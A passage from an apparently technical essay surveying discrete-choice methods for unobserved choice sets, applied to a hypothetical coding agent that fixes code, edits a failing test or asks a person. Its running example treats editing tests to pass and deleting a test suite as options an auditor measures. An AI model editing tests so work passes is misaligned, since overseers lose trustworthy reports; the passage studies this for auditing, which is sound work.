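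The ambiguity remains even if the observer knows nearly everything. Suppose it knows that fixing and editing are always possible and have weights of 4 and 2. It lacks only the probability q that asking is available and the weight w of asking. The log shows requests in 1/14 of sessions, so

q · w / (6 + w) = 1/14, which gives w = 6 / (14q − 1).

Every value of q above 1/14 has a matching w:

| Availability of asking (q) | Weight of asking (w) | Share of requests when asking is available |
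|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.46 | 7% |
| 50% | 1 | 14% |
| 10% | 15 | 71% |

All three agents fix the code in 26/42 of sessions, edit the test in 13/42 and ask in 3/42, even though the agent with a weight of 0.46 on asking avoids it and the agent with a weight of 15 prefers it to everything else. Asking is the agent's favourite option whenever q is below about 18%. A longer log gives a more precise estimate of how often the agent asks, but it doesn't identify which combination of q and weight produced that share.

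The observer needs either another kind of data or an assumption about how choice sets arise. An observer who assumes nothing about the set probabilities has to accept a range of possible utilities.

### Repeated choices from the same set

Suppose the on-call rota applies to a whole workspace, so the agent can ask either throughout its work there or not at all. The agent deals with two failing tests in each workspace. If it can ask in a fraction q of workspaces, and asks with probability p whenever it can, it asks both times with probability q · p². In 10,000 workspaces, the agent that can always ask does so both times in about 51, compared with 102 for the agent that can ask in half of them and 510 for the agent that can ask in a tenth. An agent that likes asking but can rarely do so concentrates its requests in a few workspaces.

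This calculation relies on knowing that only asking varies in availability. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, prove a more general result in which the observer knows neither how many choice sets there are nor what they contain. The observer needs at least three choices from each chooser, and four conditions have to hold:

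- The chooser's set stays the same throughout.
- Given the set, the choices are independent of one another.
- Every option in a set has some chance of being chosen.
- The choice probabilities in one set are not a weighted combination of those in the others. This is called linear independence.

The proof is constructive, so it can be followed with numbers. Take 6,174 workspaces, a number that keeps the counts whole, with someone on call in half of them and weights of 4, 2 and 1. The expected counts for the first two choices are:

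| First choice | Second: fix | Second: edit | Second: ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | 2,380 | 1,190 | 252 |
| Edit | 1,190 | 595 | 126 |
| Ask | 252 | 126 | 63 |

1. **Count the sets.** If every workspace had the same choice set, the first choice would carry no information about the second, and all the rows would be proportional. The rows for fixing and editing are proportional, but the row for asking is not. The table therefore has rank 2, meaning two linearly independent rows, and the number of choice sets equals the rank.

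2. **Shrink the table.** The row and column for editing add nothing, so the observer drops them. This leaves a matrix S with rows (2,380, 252) and (252, 63), which has an inverse.

3. **Bring in the third choice.** The observer builds the same small matrix from only those workspaces where the agent's third choice was to ask. This matrix, M, has rows (144, 36) and (36, 9). Multiplying M by the inverse of S gives a matrix with rows (0, 4/7) and (0, 1/7). Its eigenvalues, 0 and 1/7, are the probabilities of asking in the two sets. Each set contributes separately to S, and restricting the count to workspaces with a third request multiplies each contribution by that set's probability of asking. Comparing M with S recovers the multipliers.

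4. **Work out what each set contains.** Repeating step 3 for a third choice of fixing gives eigenvalues of 2/3 and 4/7, and for editing it gives 1/3 and 2/7. The three matrices have the same eigenvectors, which show which eigenvalues belong together. One set has probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so it doesn't include asking. The other has 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so it includes all three options.

5. **Find how common each set is.** Asking makes up 1/14 of all choices, and all of these come from the larger set, where its probability is 1/7. The larger set therefore has probability ½.

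The choice probabilities in the larger set give the weights 4, 2 and 1. Steps 1 to 5 don't use the logit rule, and they allow preferences to differ between choosers with different sets.

With only three choices per chooser, there can't be more sets than options, because the rank of the table can't exceed its number of rows. Aguiar and Kashaev give two ways to guarantee linear independence. If the observer sees at least 2n + 1 choices from each chooser, where n is the number of options, any collection of sets is allowed. That is seven choices for the coding agent. Three choices are also enough if the sets are nested. In their example, people who can only walk reach some restaurants, cyclists reach those and more, and people with cars reach them all. Permission levels for a coding agent would also be nested if each level added tools to the one below.

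Even so, the method needs many choosers. Aguiar and Kashaev simulated choosers who each made three choices, with five options and five nested choice sets. With 2,000 choosers, their estimator found all five sets in 29% of simulations and about four of the five on average. With 50,000 choosers, it found all five in 93.5% of simulations.

Aguiar and Kashaev then applied the method to 47,509 American households that bought breakfast cereal on three consecutive shopping trips. They grouped the cereals into five brands, one of them a catch-all for smaller brands. About 70% of households considered four or five brands, and about 16% considered only one. Under the standard assumption that everyone considers every brand, General Mills is the favourite in four of the five largest markets. In their estimates for households that did consider all five brands, it is the favourite in only one. The 34 markets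 averaged about 1,400 households each, fewer than in the smallest simulation, so some of the estimated sets are probably wrong. Aguiar and Kashaev leave measuring that uncertainty to later work.

### Changes in availability or value

A log may contain a variable that changes the agent's choice set without changing its preferences. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest advertising as an example for shoppers, since it may make them aware of a product without changing their tastes. For the coding agent, a recorded change in permissions could serve the same purpose.

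Suppose the organisation puts someone on call at all times and the log records the date of the change. If requests stay at 7% of sessions, asking was always available before the change and its weight is 0.46. If they rise to 14%, asking was available half the time and its weight is 1. If they rise to 71%, the agent prefers asking but could seldom do it before. These inferences require the observer to know that asking is available in every session after the change. If the observer knows only that availability went up, it can work out from the two shares how many times more often asking became available, but not the weight. The change must also not affect the agent's preferences. If the organisation announces the new rota in the agent's instructions and adds "ask when in doubt", a rise in requests could come from either the rota or the instruction.

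An observer can also use variables that change how much an option is worth without changing whether it is in the choice set. Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, do this with car insurance. Households choose one of five deductibles for collisions and one of six for other damage, making 30 possible bundles. Prices differ across households. Barseghyan and Molinari assume that a household has the same attitude to risk in both choices. They also assume that, among households with the same type of risk preference, the bundles a household considers don't depend on the prices or on how risk-averse the household is. Whether a household considers one deductible may still depend on whether it considers another. They prove that these assumptions identify the distribution of risk preferences if there is enough price variation between the two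 kinds of cover.

Similar reasoning applies to the coding agent if faster replies double the weight of asking. Requests then rise from 7.1% of sessions to 13.3% if asking was always available, to 12.5% if it was available half the time and to 8.3% if it was available a tenth of the time. The rise is smallest in the last case because the agent already asks in most of the sessions where it can. The observer has to know that the weight doubled, which is harder to establish than the effect of a price on an insurance contract. The reasoning also assumes that faster replies don't make the agent think of asking more often. This assumption fails if the agent had been ignoring its messaging tool because people were slow to reply.

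### Restrictions on attention

The remaining remedy is to assume something about how options enter the considered set. Aguiar and colleagues compare several such models, all of which assume that what a person considers is independent of their preferences. Under independent consideration, which Manzini and Mariotti proposed in 2014, the person notices each option with its own fixed probability, regardless of what else they notice. In Brady and Rehbeck's logit attention model of 2016, every set D has an attention weight η(D), and a person offered a menu A considers D with probability

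η(D) / Σ η(C), summed over all subsets C of A, including the empty set.

In random categorisation, the person draws a category of options at random and considers whichever of its members are on the menu.

An observer can recover the parameters of these models if they see choices from many different menus and there is a default option that people take only when they consider nothing else. Suppose the coding agent's default is to give up and leave the test failing. It gives up in 5% of sessions when the messaging tool is switched off and in 4% when it is switched on. If the agent considers each option independently, switching the tool on multiplies the chance of considering nothing else by the probability that the agent doesn't consider asking. That probability is 4/5, so the agent considers asking in 20% of sessions. The observer can calculate this without knowing the agent's preferences.

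The logit attention model takes more menus. Write d(A) for the probability of the default from menu A. The model implies that 1/d(A) equals the total attention weight of all subsets of A, divided by the weight of the empty set. If fixing is the only option on the menu, this total includes just the empty set and {fix}, so η({fix}) / η(∅) = 1/d({fix}) − 1. With the weight of {edit} found in the same way, the menu {fix, edit} leaves only one unknown:

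η({fix, edit}) / η(∅) = 1/d({fix, edit}) − 1/d({fix}) − 1/d({edit}) + 1.

The same subtraction works for larger sets. A negative result that is not due to sampling error means the model is wrong, so the restriction can be tested.

Aguiar and colleagues ran such a test online with 2,135 people, who made 12,297 choices. They offered every possible menu and varied the mental effort needed to understand the options. Pooling all effort levels, they rejected the standard model in which people consider every option, even when it allowed preferences to differ between people, but they did not reject logit attention. They rejected independent consideration at the medium and low effort levels but not at the high level. The results were also consistent with people having the same preferences at every effort level and changing only what they considered. The researchers estimated that overlooking options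 led up to 24% of people to choose worse than they could have when effort was high, compared with 4% when it was low.

Passing a statistical test doesn't prove that logit attention is right, but the failure of independent consideration matters in practice. Independent consideration is the usual assumption when there are many options, because it needs only one probability per option.

### Estimation with a hundred options

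*Scalable Estimation of Multinomial Response Models with Random Consideration Sets* (Chib and Shimizu, 2025) relaxes the assumption that choosers consider each option independently of the others, while keeping the computation manageable. It divides choosers into hidden groups. Within a group, each option has its own probability of being in a chooser's set, independently of the others, but these probabilities differ between groups. If one group tends to consider meat dishes and another vegetarian ones, then across the whole population, choosers who consider one meat dish are more likely to consider another. With enough groups, a mixture of this kind can represent any distribution over choice sets. With six groups and 101 options, the mixture has 611 parameters, whereas a separate probability for every set would require more than 10³⁰. The method doesn't fix the number of groups in advance.

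The algorithm is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long series of plausible values for everything unknown. In each round, it goes through each chooser's options and proposes to include or exclude each one, using the probability for the chooser's current group. It then decides whether to accept the proposal:

- It always rejects the removal of an option that the chooser has picked, because the recorded choices would then be impossible.
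- It always accepts the removal of an option that the chooser has never picked. With fewer rivals, the recorded choices become more probable.
- It accepts the addition of an option with a probability equal to the likelihood of the chooser's record with the option, divided by the likelihood without it.

The algorithm then updates the utilities, the groups and the probabilities within each group, and begins another round, without ever having to list all the sets.

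Suppose the coding agent makes ten decisions in a workspace without a request. If asking has a weight of 1, the algorithm accepts a proposal to add asking to the choice set with probability 21%, the chance we found earlier of ten decisions without a request. If asking has a weight of 15, the probability is (6/21)¹⁰, about four in a million. The less often the agent would pass over an available option, the stronger the evidence that an option it never chose was unavailable.

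In one of Chib and Shimizu's simulations, the chooser's true choice set is {1, 3, 4}, but the chooser picks only options 1 and 4 in the first ten periods. The method then gives the set {1, 4} a probability of 84% and the true set 11%. In period 11 the chooser picks option 3, and the probability of the true set rises to 97%. Using past choices as the choice set would also have given {1, 4} after ten periods, but it would not have shown that other sets were possible.

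In another simulation, choosers had four options and tended to consider them in pairs, so consideration was not independent. Each chooser made five choices. With 200 choosers, Chib and Shimizu's 95% intervals for the utility of one option contained the true value in 98% of simulated data sets, while intervals computed by assuming independent consideration never contained it.

They also analysed 25,849 cereal purchases by 1,880 households that chose among 101 brands. Earlier studies of this kind had handled at most about ten. Every 1,000 draws took 124 minutes on a desktop computer, so the full run of 20,000 draws would take about 41 hours. The same model without hidden sets took 67 minutes per 1,000 draws. The data strongly supported dependent consideration, and the model with hidden sets also tended to predict purchases in the following two months better.

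Better prediction doesn't establish that the estimated sets are correct, since nobody knows which cereals these households considered. Chib and Shimizu prove that their estimates approach the true utilities and set probabilities if each chooser makes enough choices. For 101 brands, the proof requires at least 205 purchases per household, but these households averaged 13.7 shopping trips. The proof also doesn't cover individual differences in price sensitivity, which their main cereal model includes. The method may still work with less data, because the required number of purchases is sufficient rather than necessary, and estimates in simulations with such differences still moved towards the true values.

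The two cereal studies found opposite effects of ignoring choice sets on estimates of price sensitivity. Aguiar and Kashaev found that it made demand look too sensitive to price for almost every brand in their largest market, while Chib and Shimizu found that it made demand look too insensitive for all but one brand. The studies used different data and models, but their conflicting results mean an observer can't correct for hidden choice sets with a standard adjustment in one direction.

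### Conditions for a software agent

None of these four papers tests a software agent, but some of their requirements would be easier to meet for a coding agent than for a shopper. An operator can record which tools are installed, switch them on and off to create different menus, and restart the agent many times from the same saved state. Restarting also helps keep repeated choices independent. Within one session, an agent that has just asked a person may ask again only because the earlier exchange is still in its context. Suppose asking is always available with a weight of 0.46, and the agent copies its previous choice one time in 13. It will ask twice in a row as often as an agent that can ask in half of its workspaces and has a weight of 1, so an observer who counted only these double requests could not distinguish the two agents.

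A stable choice set is harder to guarantee, because restarting the agent restores what it can do, but it may think of the messaging tool in one run and not in the next. Suppose asking has a weight of 1 and enters the set at random for each decision, with probability ½. The agent then asks with probability 1/14 each time, and twice in a row with probability 1/196. An agent that always considers asking but gives it a weight of 0.46 has the same probabilities. No number of repeated choices from the same menu can distinguish these two agents, so the observer would need to vary the menu or assume a model of attention.

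The agent's choices also have to vary. If the operator sets a language model to produce its most probable output every time, it may choose the same action on every restart, and the observer then can't distinguish options it rejected from options it never considered. Finally, if the observer wants to use giving up as the default option, the agent should give up only when it has thought of nothing else to do. If a coding agent stops because it judges every available fix too risky, the calculation would wrongly count this as inattention.

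## Logit estimation from a subset of the options

The models in the previous section estimate the agent's choice sets as well as its utilities. An observer who wants only the utilities may not need to estimate the choice sets. Because the logit rule satisfies IIA, comparing the option the agent chose with a few of the options it rejected can be enough.

### McFadden's sampling result

In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, McFadden (1978) developed this idea for households choosing a home. The list of available dwellings can be too long to process, so he proposed keeping the dwelling the household chose, adding a sample of those it rejected, and fitting the logit rule to this smaller set. In his problem, the researcher knows the full choice set and controls the sampling.

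Let w(i) be the weight of option i and W the total weight of the full choice set. After the agent chooses i, the observer draws a smaller set D that includes i. The drawing rule produces D with probability π(D | i). The probability that the agent chooses i and the observer then draws D is

(w(i) / W) · π(D | i).

A different choice might have led to the same D, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that i was the choice:

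P(i | D) = w(i) · π(D | i) / Σ w(j) · π(D | j), summed over every option j in D.

W appears in every term and cancels, so everything outside D drops out. To estimate the utilities, the observer adds the correction term log π(D | i) to the utility of each option i in D and then fits an ordinary logit model. McFadden requires π(D | j) to be above zero for every j in D, which means that choosing any option in D could have produced D. If π(D | j) is also the same for every j in D, which McFadden calls the uniform conditioning property, the correction cancels too and the observer can ignore it.

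Suppose the coding agent can always ask a person and makes 210 decisions, with 120 fixes, 60 edits and 30 requests. For each decision, the observer picks one of the two rejected options at random. Every π is then ½, so no correction is needed. Suppose instead that the observer picks rejected options in proportion to their popularity, so that a fix is paired with editing 2/3 of the time and an edit is paired with fixing 4/5 of the time. The table shows the expected counts.

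| Sampled set | Equal sampling | Sampling by popularity | Odds after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix, edit | 60 to 30 | 80 to 48 | 2 to 1 |
| Fix, ask | 60 to 15 | 40 to 20 | 4 to 1 |
| Edit, ask | 30 to 15 | 12 to 10 | 2 to 1 |

Equal sampling gives the true odds of fixing over editing, 2 to 1, without correction. Sampling by popularity gives odds of 1.67 to 1, which understates the agent's preference for fixing. Dividing these odds by the ratio of the sampling probabilities, (2/3)/(4/5), restores 2 to 1.

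Unequal sampling can also arise from a design that looks fair. In one of McFadden's examples, the researcher divides the dwellings into groups, keeps the chosen dwelling and draws one dwelling from each of the other groups. Suppose two of the groups are communities, one with 100 dwellings and the other with 10. If a household chose a particular home in the large community, the chance of drawing a particular home in the small one is 1/10. If it chose the home in the small community, the chance of drawing the one in the large community is 1/100. Without the correction, the estimated odds of choosing the home in the large community over the one in the small community would be ten times too high.

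Sampling the rejected options makes the estimate somewhat less precise. After 70 decisions, the approximate 95% interval for the odds of fixing over editing was 1.2 to 3.4 with all three options in the likelihood, and 1.0 to 3.9 with only one rejected option sampled per decision.

### When the sample includes an unavailable option

McFadden's result assumes that the agent could have chosen any option in D. Suppose again that nobody is on call in half of the sessions. In 84 sessions, the agent then fixes the code 52 times, edits the test 26 times and asks 6 times. If the observer still samples one rejected option at random from the full list, the pair of fixing and asking comes up 26 times when the agent fixed the code and 3 times when it asked. The estimated odds of fixing over asking are 8.67 to 1, the same error that the observer made by assuming that asking was always available.

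Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) show in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* that the error grows with the unavailable options' share of the assumed set's total weight. For the coding agent, that share is 1/7 when asking has a weight of 1 and 8/14 when it has a weight of 8. They also simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. Assuming that everyone had all five options produced an 11% error in the estimated coefficient when 10% of the people lacked one option, and a 57% error when 30% had only two options.

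### Past choices as the choice set

An observer who doesn't know the choice set can't draw a random sample from it, but the log does show some of what it contained. If the coding agent has asked a person before, asking was available then and the agent considered it. Crawford and colleagues use the term sufficient set for a combination of observed choices that lies within the true choice set. They suggest several ways to build one:

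- If the options are stable, use everything the agent chose at any time.
- If the options can only grow, use what the agent has chosen up to that point.
- If several agents face the same options, combine their choices.

The survey claimed that any such set would give consistent estimates. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, points out that this is not always true, because the choice being explained also helps determine the set. Suppose a coding agent never has anyone to ask, so it can only fix the code, which it does 2/3 of the time, or edit the test, which it does 1/3 of the time. The observer sees two decisions in each workspace and builds the set from both. Two fixes or two edits give a set with one option, which carries no information about preferences, so only workspaces with one fix and one edit are informative.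 In those, the second decision is equally likely to be either, so the observer estimates odds of 1 to 1 regardless of the true weights.

Guevara derives the missing correction. If m(i) is the number of times option i appears among the past choices and the current one, then

π(D | i) = K · m(i) / P(i),

where P(i) is the probability of choosing i from the true set and K is the same for every option in D. For one fix and one edit, both counts are 1, so the correction multiplies each weight by 1/P(i) and cancels out the preference entirely. With a long history, the share of past choices that went to i approaches P(i). The ratio m(i)/P(i) then becomes nearly equal for all the options, and the correction cancels.

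This argument requires that how the agent chooses, which options it considers, and the attributes of those options, such as cost or duration, stay the same throughout the history. Guevara notes that recent choices are more likely to meet these conditions, but a short history gives a poor estimate of P(i).

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, accept the objection and change their rules for building the sets. In the amended version for growing options, the set at each decision contains only what the agent chose earlier. If the current choice is new, the observer drops that decision. Suppose the coding agent's log reads fix, edit, edit, fix, ask, fix:

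- The first, second and fifth decisions drop out, because the agent had not made those choices before.
- The third and fourth are an edit and a fix, each from the set {fix, edit}.
- The sixth is a fix from the set {fix, edit, ask}.

The set no longer depends on the current choice, so no correction is necessary. Once both fixing and editing are in the set, the agent fixes twice as often as it edits, no matter how short the history is. The rule also solves the on-call problem if each workspace either always or never has someone on call. With a separate history for each workspace, asking enters the set only after the agent has asked there, and from then on the agent fixes four times as often as it asks.

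Another method, which the economist Gary Chamberlain proposed in 1980, compares the recorded sequence of choices with its possible reorderings. It satisfies the uniform conditioning property without modification, but it can't recover constant weights, because if nothing changes between decisions, a fix followed by an edit is as likely as an edit followed by a fix. The method could show how faster replies change the value of asking, but not the agent's baseline value for asking.

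Crawford and colleagues applied the amended rule for growing options to purchases of chocolate bars by women in the UK, who had more than 100 products to choose from. The average price coefficient was −1.74 if the women considered every product, −0.78 with sets built from all their earlier purchases and −0.60 with sets built from the previous 12 months. Nobody knows which bars the women considered, so we can't tell from the data which figure is closest to the truth, but the researchers could test whether the estimates were stable. If 12 months of purchases make a valid set, shortening the history to 11 months should change the estimates only by chance. For about two thirds of the women, the 12-month and 11-month price estimates did not differ significantly at the 10% level. When the estimates do differ, the test can't tell whether the cause is a wrong choice set or a failure of IIA.

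### The 2026 consistency proof

Guevara returned to the problem in 2026 and proved that, for sets that include the current choice, the ordinary logit model's estimates approach the true coefficients as the number of people and the number of past choices per person both grow without limit. The proof assumes that the noise is that of the standard logit model and is unrelated to the options' attributes. It also assumes that the choice probabilities stay constant, which again requires stable preferences, considered sets and attributes.

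The limit in the number of past choices does much of the work. An agent that keeps choosing from a fixed set will eventually choose everything in it, and its past choices are then the true choice set. The practical question is how good the estimates are before that happens. For the coding agent with nobody to ask, the estimated odds of fixing over editing are as follows, against a true value of 2:

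| Past choices | Estimated odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 1.97 |

Guevara's simulations show the same bias towards indifference. Each of 1,000 simulated people considered 10 of 100 options, and their utility depended on three attributes. With five past choices, the estimate of a coefficient with a true value of 0.5 averaged 0.185, and the other two shrank by about the same proportion. The ratios between coefficients were nearly right, so the method recovered how people traded one attribute against another but made their choices look much more erratic than they were. With 40 past choices, the estimate was only 0.425.

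Guevara leaves open whether a fixed number of past choices could be enough for exact consistency. One is too few, because the last choice is then equally likely to be either of the two options in the set. Crawford and colleagues' amended rule avoids this problem by discarding first-time choices, which removes little data from a log with thousands of decisions.

In Guevara's simulations, when the attributes changed from one choice to the next, the ratio was 13% too low with five past choices. The error became negligible only with 40 past choices, when three quarters of the sets were complete. Most of the error came from one coefficient, and the other two were almost exactly right.

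### Permissions, updates and untried actions

These methods come from research on housing, shopping and travel, and none of the papers applies them to AI agents. An operator can change what an agent is able to do, and what it prefers, much more abruptly than a shopper's circumstances usually change.

A past request shows only that the coding agent could ask a person at that time. If the agent asked someone early on and the rota then leaves nobody to ask in half of its later sessions, the observer still counts asking as an option in all of them and again estimates the odds of fixing over asking at 8.67 to 1. Past choices are a safe guide to the current options if the operator only adds permissions. If the operator only removes them, the observer can infer earlier options from later choices, because anything the agent did later must have been possible earlier. If permissions change in both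 directions, the observer has to start a new history whenever the operator withdraws a permission, which requires a record of the withdrawals.

A model update can change the weights without changing the tools. Suppose an update raises the weight of editing tests from 2 to 8, and the log covers 91 sessions before the update and 91 after it. The agent fixes the code 52 times and edits the test 26 times before the update, then fixes the code 28 times and edits the test 56 times after it. An observer who pools the sessions counts 80 fixes and 82 edits and concludes that the agent is almost indifferent between the two, though neither version is. The pooled log follows a mixture of two logit rules, so the cancellation fails. Nerella and Bhat note that sampling has no consistency guarantee for mixed logit models.

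If the log records the date of the update, the observer can estimate each version's weights separately. Under the amended rule, choices from before the update can still help show what the new version was able to do. They don't show which options it considered, since those may never include the messaging tool. Under the conditions of the 2026 proof, the observer has to discard all the older history, because the choice probabilities have changed.

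If the coding agent has never deleted the test suite, deletion never enters a set of past choices, so the likelihood contains no term for it and the observer can't estimate its weight. The estimates are the same whether the agent lacked permission to delete the suite, never thought of it, or considered and rejected it every time. An observer auditing the agent may care more about which of these is true than about the odds of fixing over editing.

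Permission records would provide some of the missing evidence. If they show that the agent could have deleted the suite in each of 1,000 sessions and never did, the observer can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 0.3% of such sessions. If the agent considered deletion every time and the other weights add up to 7, this bound puts the weight of deletion below about 0.02. An observer who uses only the set of past choices leaves this evidence out, because any untried action might have been unavailable.

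The observer can also look at other copies of the agent. If all copies run the same model with the same permissions and consider the same options, and one of them has deleted a test suite, then deletion belongs in every copy's set of options.

Alternatively, the observer can describe each action by its attributes, as McFadden did with dwellings, and calculate the utility of an untried action from coefficients estimated on the others. This works only for attributes that vary among the actions the agent has taken. If fixing, editing and asking differ in how long they take but can all be undone, the observer may be able to estimate a coefficient for time from the log, but not one for causing permanent damage.

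## Bounds on the objective when the missing options are not random

Suppose an operator lets half of its coding agents edit tests, and those agents do so in 1/7 of their sessions. An observer wants to know how often the agents would edit tests if all of them had permission. If the operator chose that half at random, the answer is about 1/7, because the two halves should behave alike. If the observer doesn't know how the operator chose, the other half might, if allowed, edit tests in none of their sessions or in all of them. The overall share could then be anything from 1/14 (7%) to 8/14 (57%).

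A longer log would give a more precise estimate of the 1/7 but would not narrow this range. The share is partially identified, with sharp bounds of 7% and 57%, meaning that the log is compatible with every value between them and none outside them.

Operators rarely assign permissions at random. An operator worried about tampering will give write access to the agents it expects to use it well, and those are the agents least likely to edit a failing test. Shopping sites do something similar when they show people what an algorithm predicts they will buy. Most of the methods described so far assume that an agent's options are unrelated to its preferences. Aguiar and Kashaev's method is an exception, but it requires several choices by each agent from an unchanged set of options.

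### Choice-set confounding

*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) is about the errors that arise when choosers with different preferences also get different options. Suppose half of the coding agents are careful and, with permission, would edit the test in 1/7 of sessions, while the other half are careless and would do so in 3/7. If all the agents have permission, the average is 2/7 (29%), as in the running example. If the operator gives permission to 90% of the careful agents and 10% of the careless ones, the agents with permission edit the test in only 17% of sessions. An operator who assumed this rate was typical and gave every agent permission would see it rise to 29%.

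This kind of confounding can also make one option seem to change the appeal of another. In an example by Tomlinson and colleagues, a quarter of the population are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat a quarter of the time. The rest are dog people, who pick the dog three quarters of the time. Adding fish changes nobody's choice, but three quarters of the cat people see only cats and dogs, while three quarters of the dog people see fish as well. Dogs then get 50% of the choices without fish and 70% with fish, so fish seem to make dogs more attractive. If everyone saw the same options, dogs would get 62.5% either way. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a population in which everyone follows the logit rule can produce any pattern of choice probabilities when the options people see depend on their preferences in this way.

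They found signs of this in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Among 1,661 commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among 829 who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. An extra option can't raise the share of an existing one in any fixed mixture of logit choosers, so other researchers had used these surveys to test models in which options affect each other's appeal. Such a model fit the commuting data significantly better than the plain logit rule, but most of the advantage disappeared once both models included the commuters' personal characteristics, and the rest was not significant at the 5% level. The same happened with the shopping trips, probably because the compilers of both surveys had worked out each person's options from those characteristics. For example, they counted driving as an option only for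 people with a licence and a car in the household.

Tomlinson and colleagues adapt several corrections from causal inference. One of these, inverse probability weighting, divides each observation by the probability that a chooser with the same recorded characteristics would get that choice set. If the log shows which coding agents are careful, each session of a careful agent with permission counts 1/0.9 times, each session of a careless agent with permission counts ten times, and the weighted share of edits is 2/7, the correct value. The method requires that the recorded characteristics explain the whole connection between choosers and their options, and that every kind of chooser has some chance of getting every choice set. If no careless agent ever has permission, there are no sessions of careless agents with permission to weight, and the observer has only the earlier bounds of 7% and 57%.

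Regression instead includes the characteristics in the utility function. This works if the characteristics capture all the relevant differences in preferences, which is usually harder than explaining how people got their options. An observer can also combine regression with weighting, so that each method's guarantee still holds if the other's assumptions fail, but the estimates are noisier.

In data on Expedia hotel bookings, the choice set is a page of search results and the characteristics include the size of the party. Weighting these data greatly reduced the apparent dislike of high prices. This makes sense if Expedia mostly shows people hotels that suit them, since they can then take the cheapest. The corrected estimates remain unchecked because nobody observed what the same customers would choose from a random set of hotels.

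For data without characteristics, Tomlinson and colleagues group choosers by the options they saw and fit a separate logit model to each group. In the YOOCHOOSE data set of online shopping sessions, this approach described purchases better than a mixture of logit models that ignored how people got their options. The approach can only make predictions for choosers who are already in the data.

Testing on held-out data can fail to reveal the problem. In simulations with 20 items, stronger confounding improved the uncorrected models' predictions for new choices from the same source but worsened their predictions for randomly drawn choice sets. An observer who validates a model of the coding agents on more sessions under the same permission policy could be misled in the same way.

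### Assuming only a minimum number of options

These corrections need a record of the choice sets, which many logs lack. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) makes only one assumption about the sets, that each contains at least κ options, where κ is known and is two or more. The sets can otherwise arise in any way, and can depend on the chooser's preferences in any way. The method also needs a utility model with a known form and unknown parameters to estimate.

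If a choice set contains at least κ of the n feasible options, it leaves out at most n − κ. Even if the missing options are the agent's favourites, the agent still chooses one of its n − κ + 1 best. The coding agent has n = 3 feasible options, so if its choice set always contains at least two of them, it chooses its best or second-best.

In the log where nobody was on call half the time, the agent fixed the code in 26 of 42 sessions, edited the test in 13 and asked in 3. Fixing the code therefore ranked last in at most 16 of the 42 decisions (38%), where the ranking includes the noise and so can differ between decisions. The log supports no stronger conclusion about the rank of fixing the code. It could have ranked first in every decision, if it was missing from the choice set in those 16, or in none, if a better option was missing whenever the agent fixed the code.

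κ can't be 1, because single-option choice sets can explain any log. This matters for an agent that sometimes carries out the first action it thinks of. Barseghyan and colleagues give a weaker version of the assumption that allows single-option sets up to a known frequency. If these make up no more than a tenth of decisions, however the agent ranks its options, the limit for fixing rises from 38% to 42%.

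To bound the utilities, the observer goes through candidate values and checks each against a list of inequalities. For every group K of fewer than κ options, the candidate must satisfy

P(the choice is in K) ≤ P(at least one option in K is among the n − κ + 1 best).

The left side comes from the log and the right side from the candidate utilities. The observer keeps every candidate that passes all the checks. The bounds are sharp because, by a theorem Zvi Artstein proved in 1983, each of these candidates would reproduce the log exactly under some way of forming choice sets.

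For the coding agent, the groups are the single options, so there are three checks. Under the logit rule with weights of 4, 2 and 1, fixing ranks last if the order is edit, ask, fix or ask, edit, fix:

2/7 · 1/5 + 1/7 · 2/6 = 11/105, or about 10%.

This is well below the limit of 38%, and these weights also pass the other two checks. But equal weights, under which each option ranks last a third of the time, pass all three checks too, so the log is also consistent with an agent that is indifferent between the three options.

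Even if the observer knew that fixing and editing had weights of 4 and 2, the weight of asking could be anything from 0.13 upwards. If fixing and editing were always available, it would have to be at least 0.46. An agent with a weight of 0.13 on asking would ask in only 2% of sessions if all three options were always available. But it could ask in 7% of the sessions in the log if its favourite option was missing whenever asking was its second choice.

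The number of inequalities grows quickly with the number of options, but many are redundant, and Barseghyan and colleagues give rules for dropping them. In a simulation with 101 ordered options, the calculation took less than 20 minutes on one workstation. A logit model with 17 options, where those rules didn't apply, needed more than 300,000 inequalities and about 19 hours.

### Bounds on attitudes to risk

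Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to 111,890 American households that bought collision insurance for their cars. Each household chose a deductible (the part of a claim it pays itself) of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. The researchers knew the prices each household faced and estimated its probability of making a claim, but didn't know which deductibles it had considered. They assumed that every household considered at least three, the highest minimum the data allowed.

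Their results are easiest to read as a risk premium, which is how much more than the expected loss of $100 a household would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. For a household with average risk aversion, the 95% confidence interval for this premium is $62 to $307. The choices are consistent with at least a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk. Earlier studies had assumed that people considered every deductible, and had often found implausibly strong risk aversion. One of them, by Cohen and Einav, implies a premium of $267, which is within the interval, but the interval also includes much lower premiums.

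These bounds are more informative than the coding agent's because prices and claim probabilities differed between households, and each combination of price and probability adds its own inequalities. The coding agent's log has no such variation. Noise in the choices can also weaken the bounds. The main insurance model has no noise, so households facing the same prices and claim probabilities choose differently only because of their risk aversion and their choice sets. When the researchers added logit noise with a standard deviation of half the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the bounds no longer ruled out that every household was indifferent to risk. An observer of a language model that samples its actions at random could face the same difficulty.

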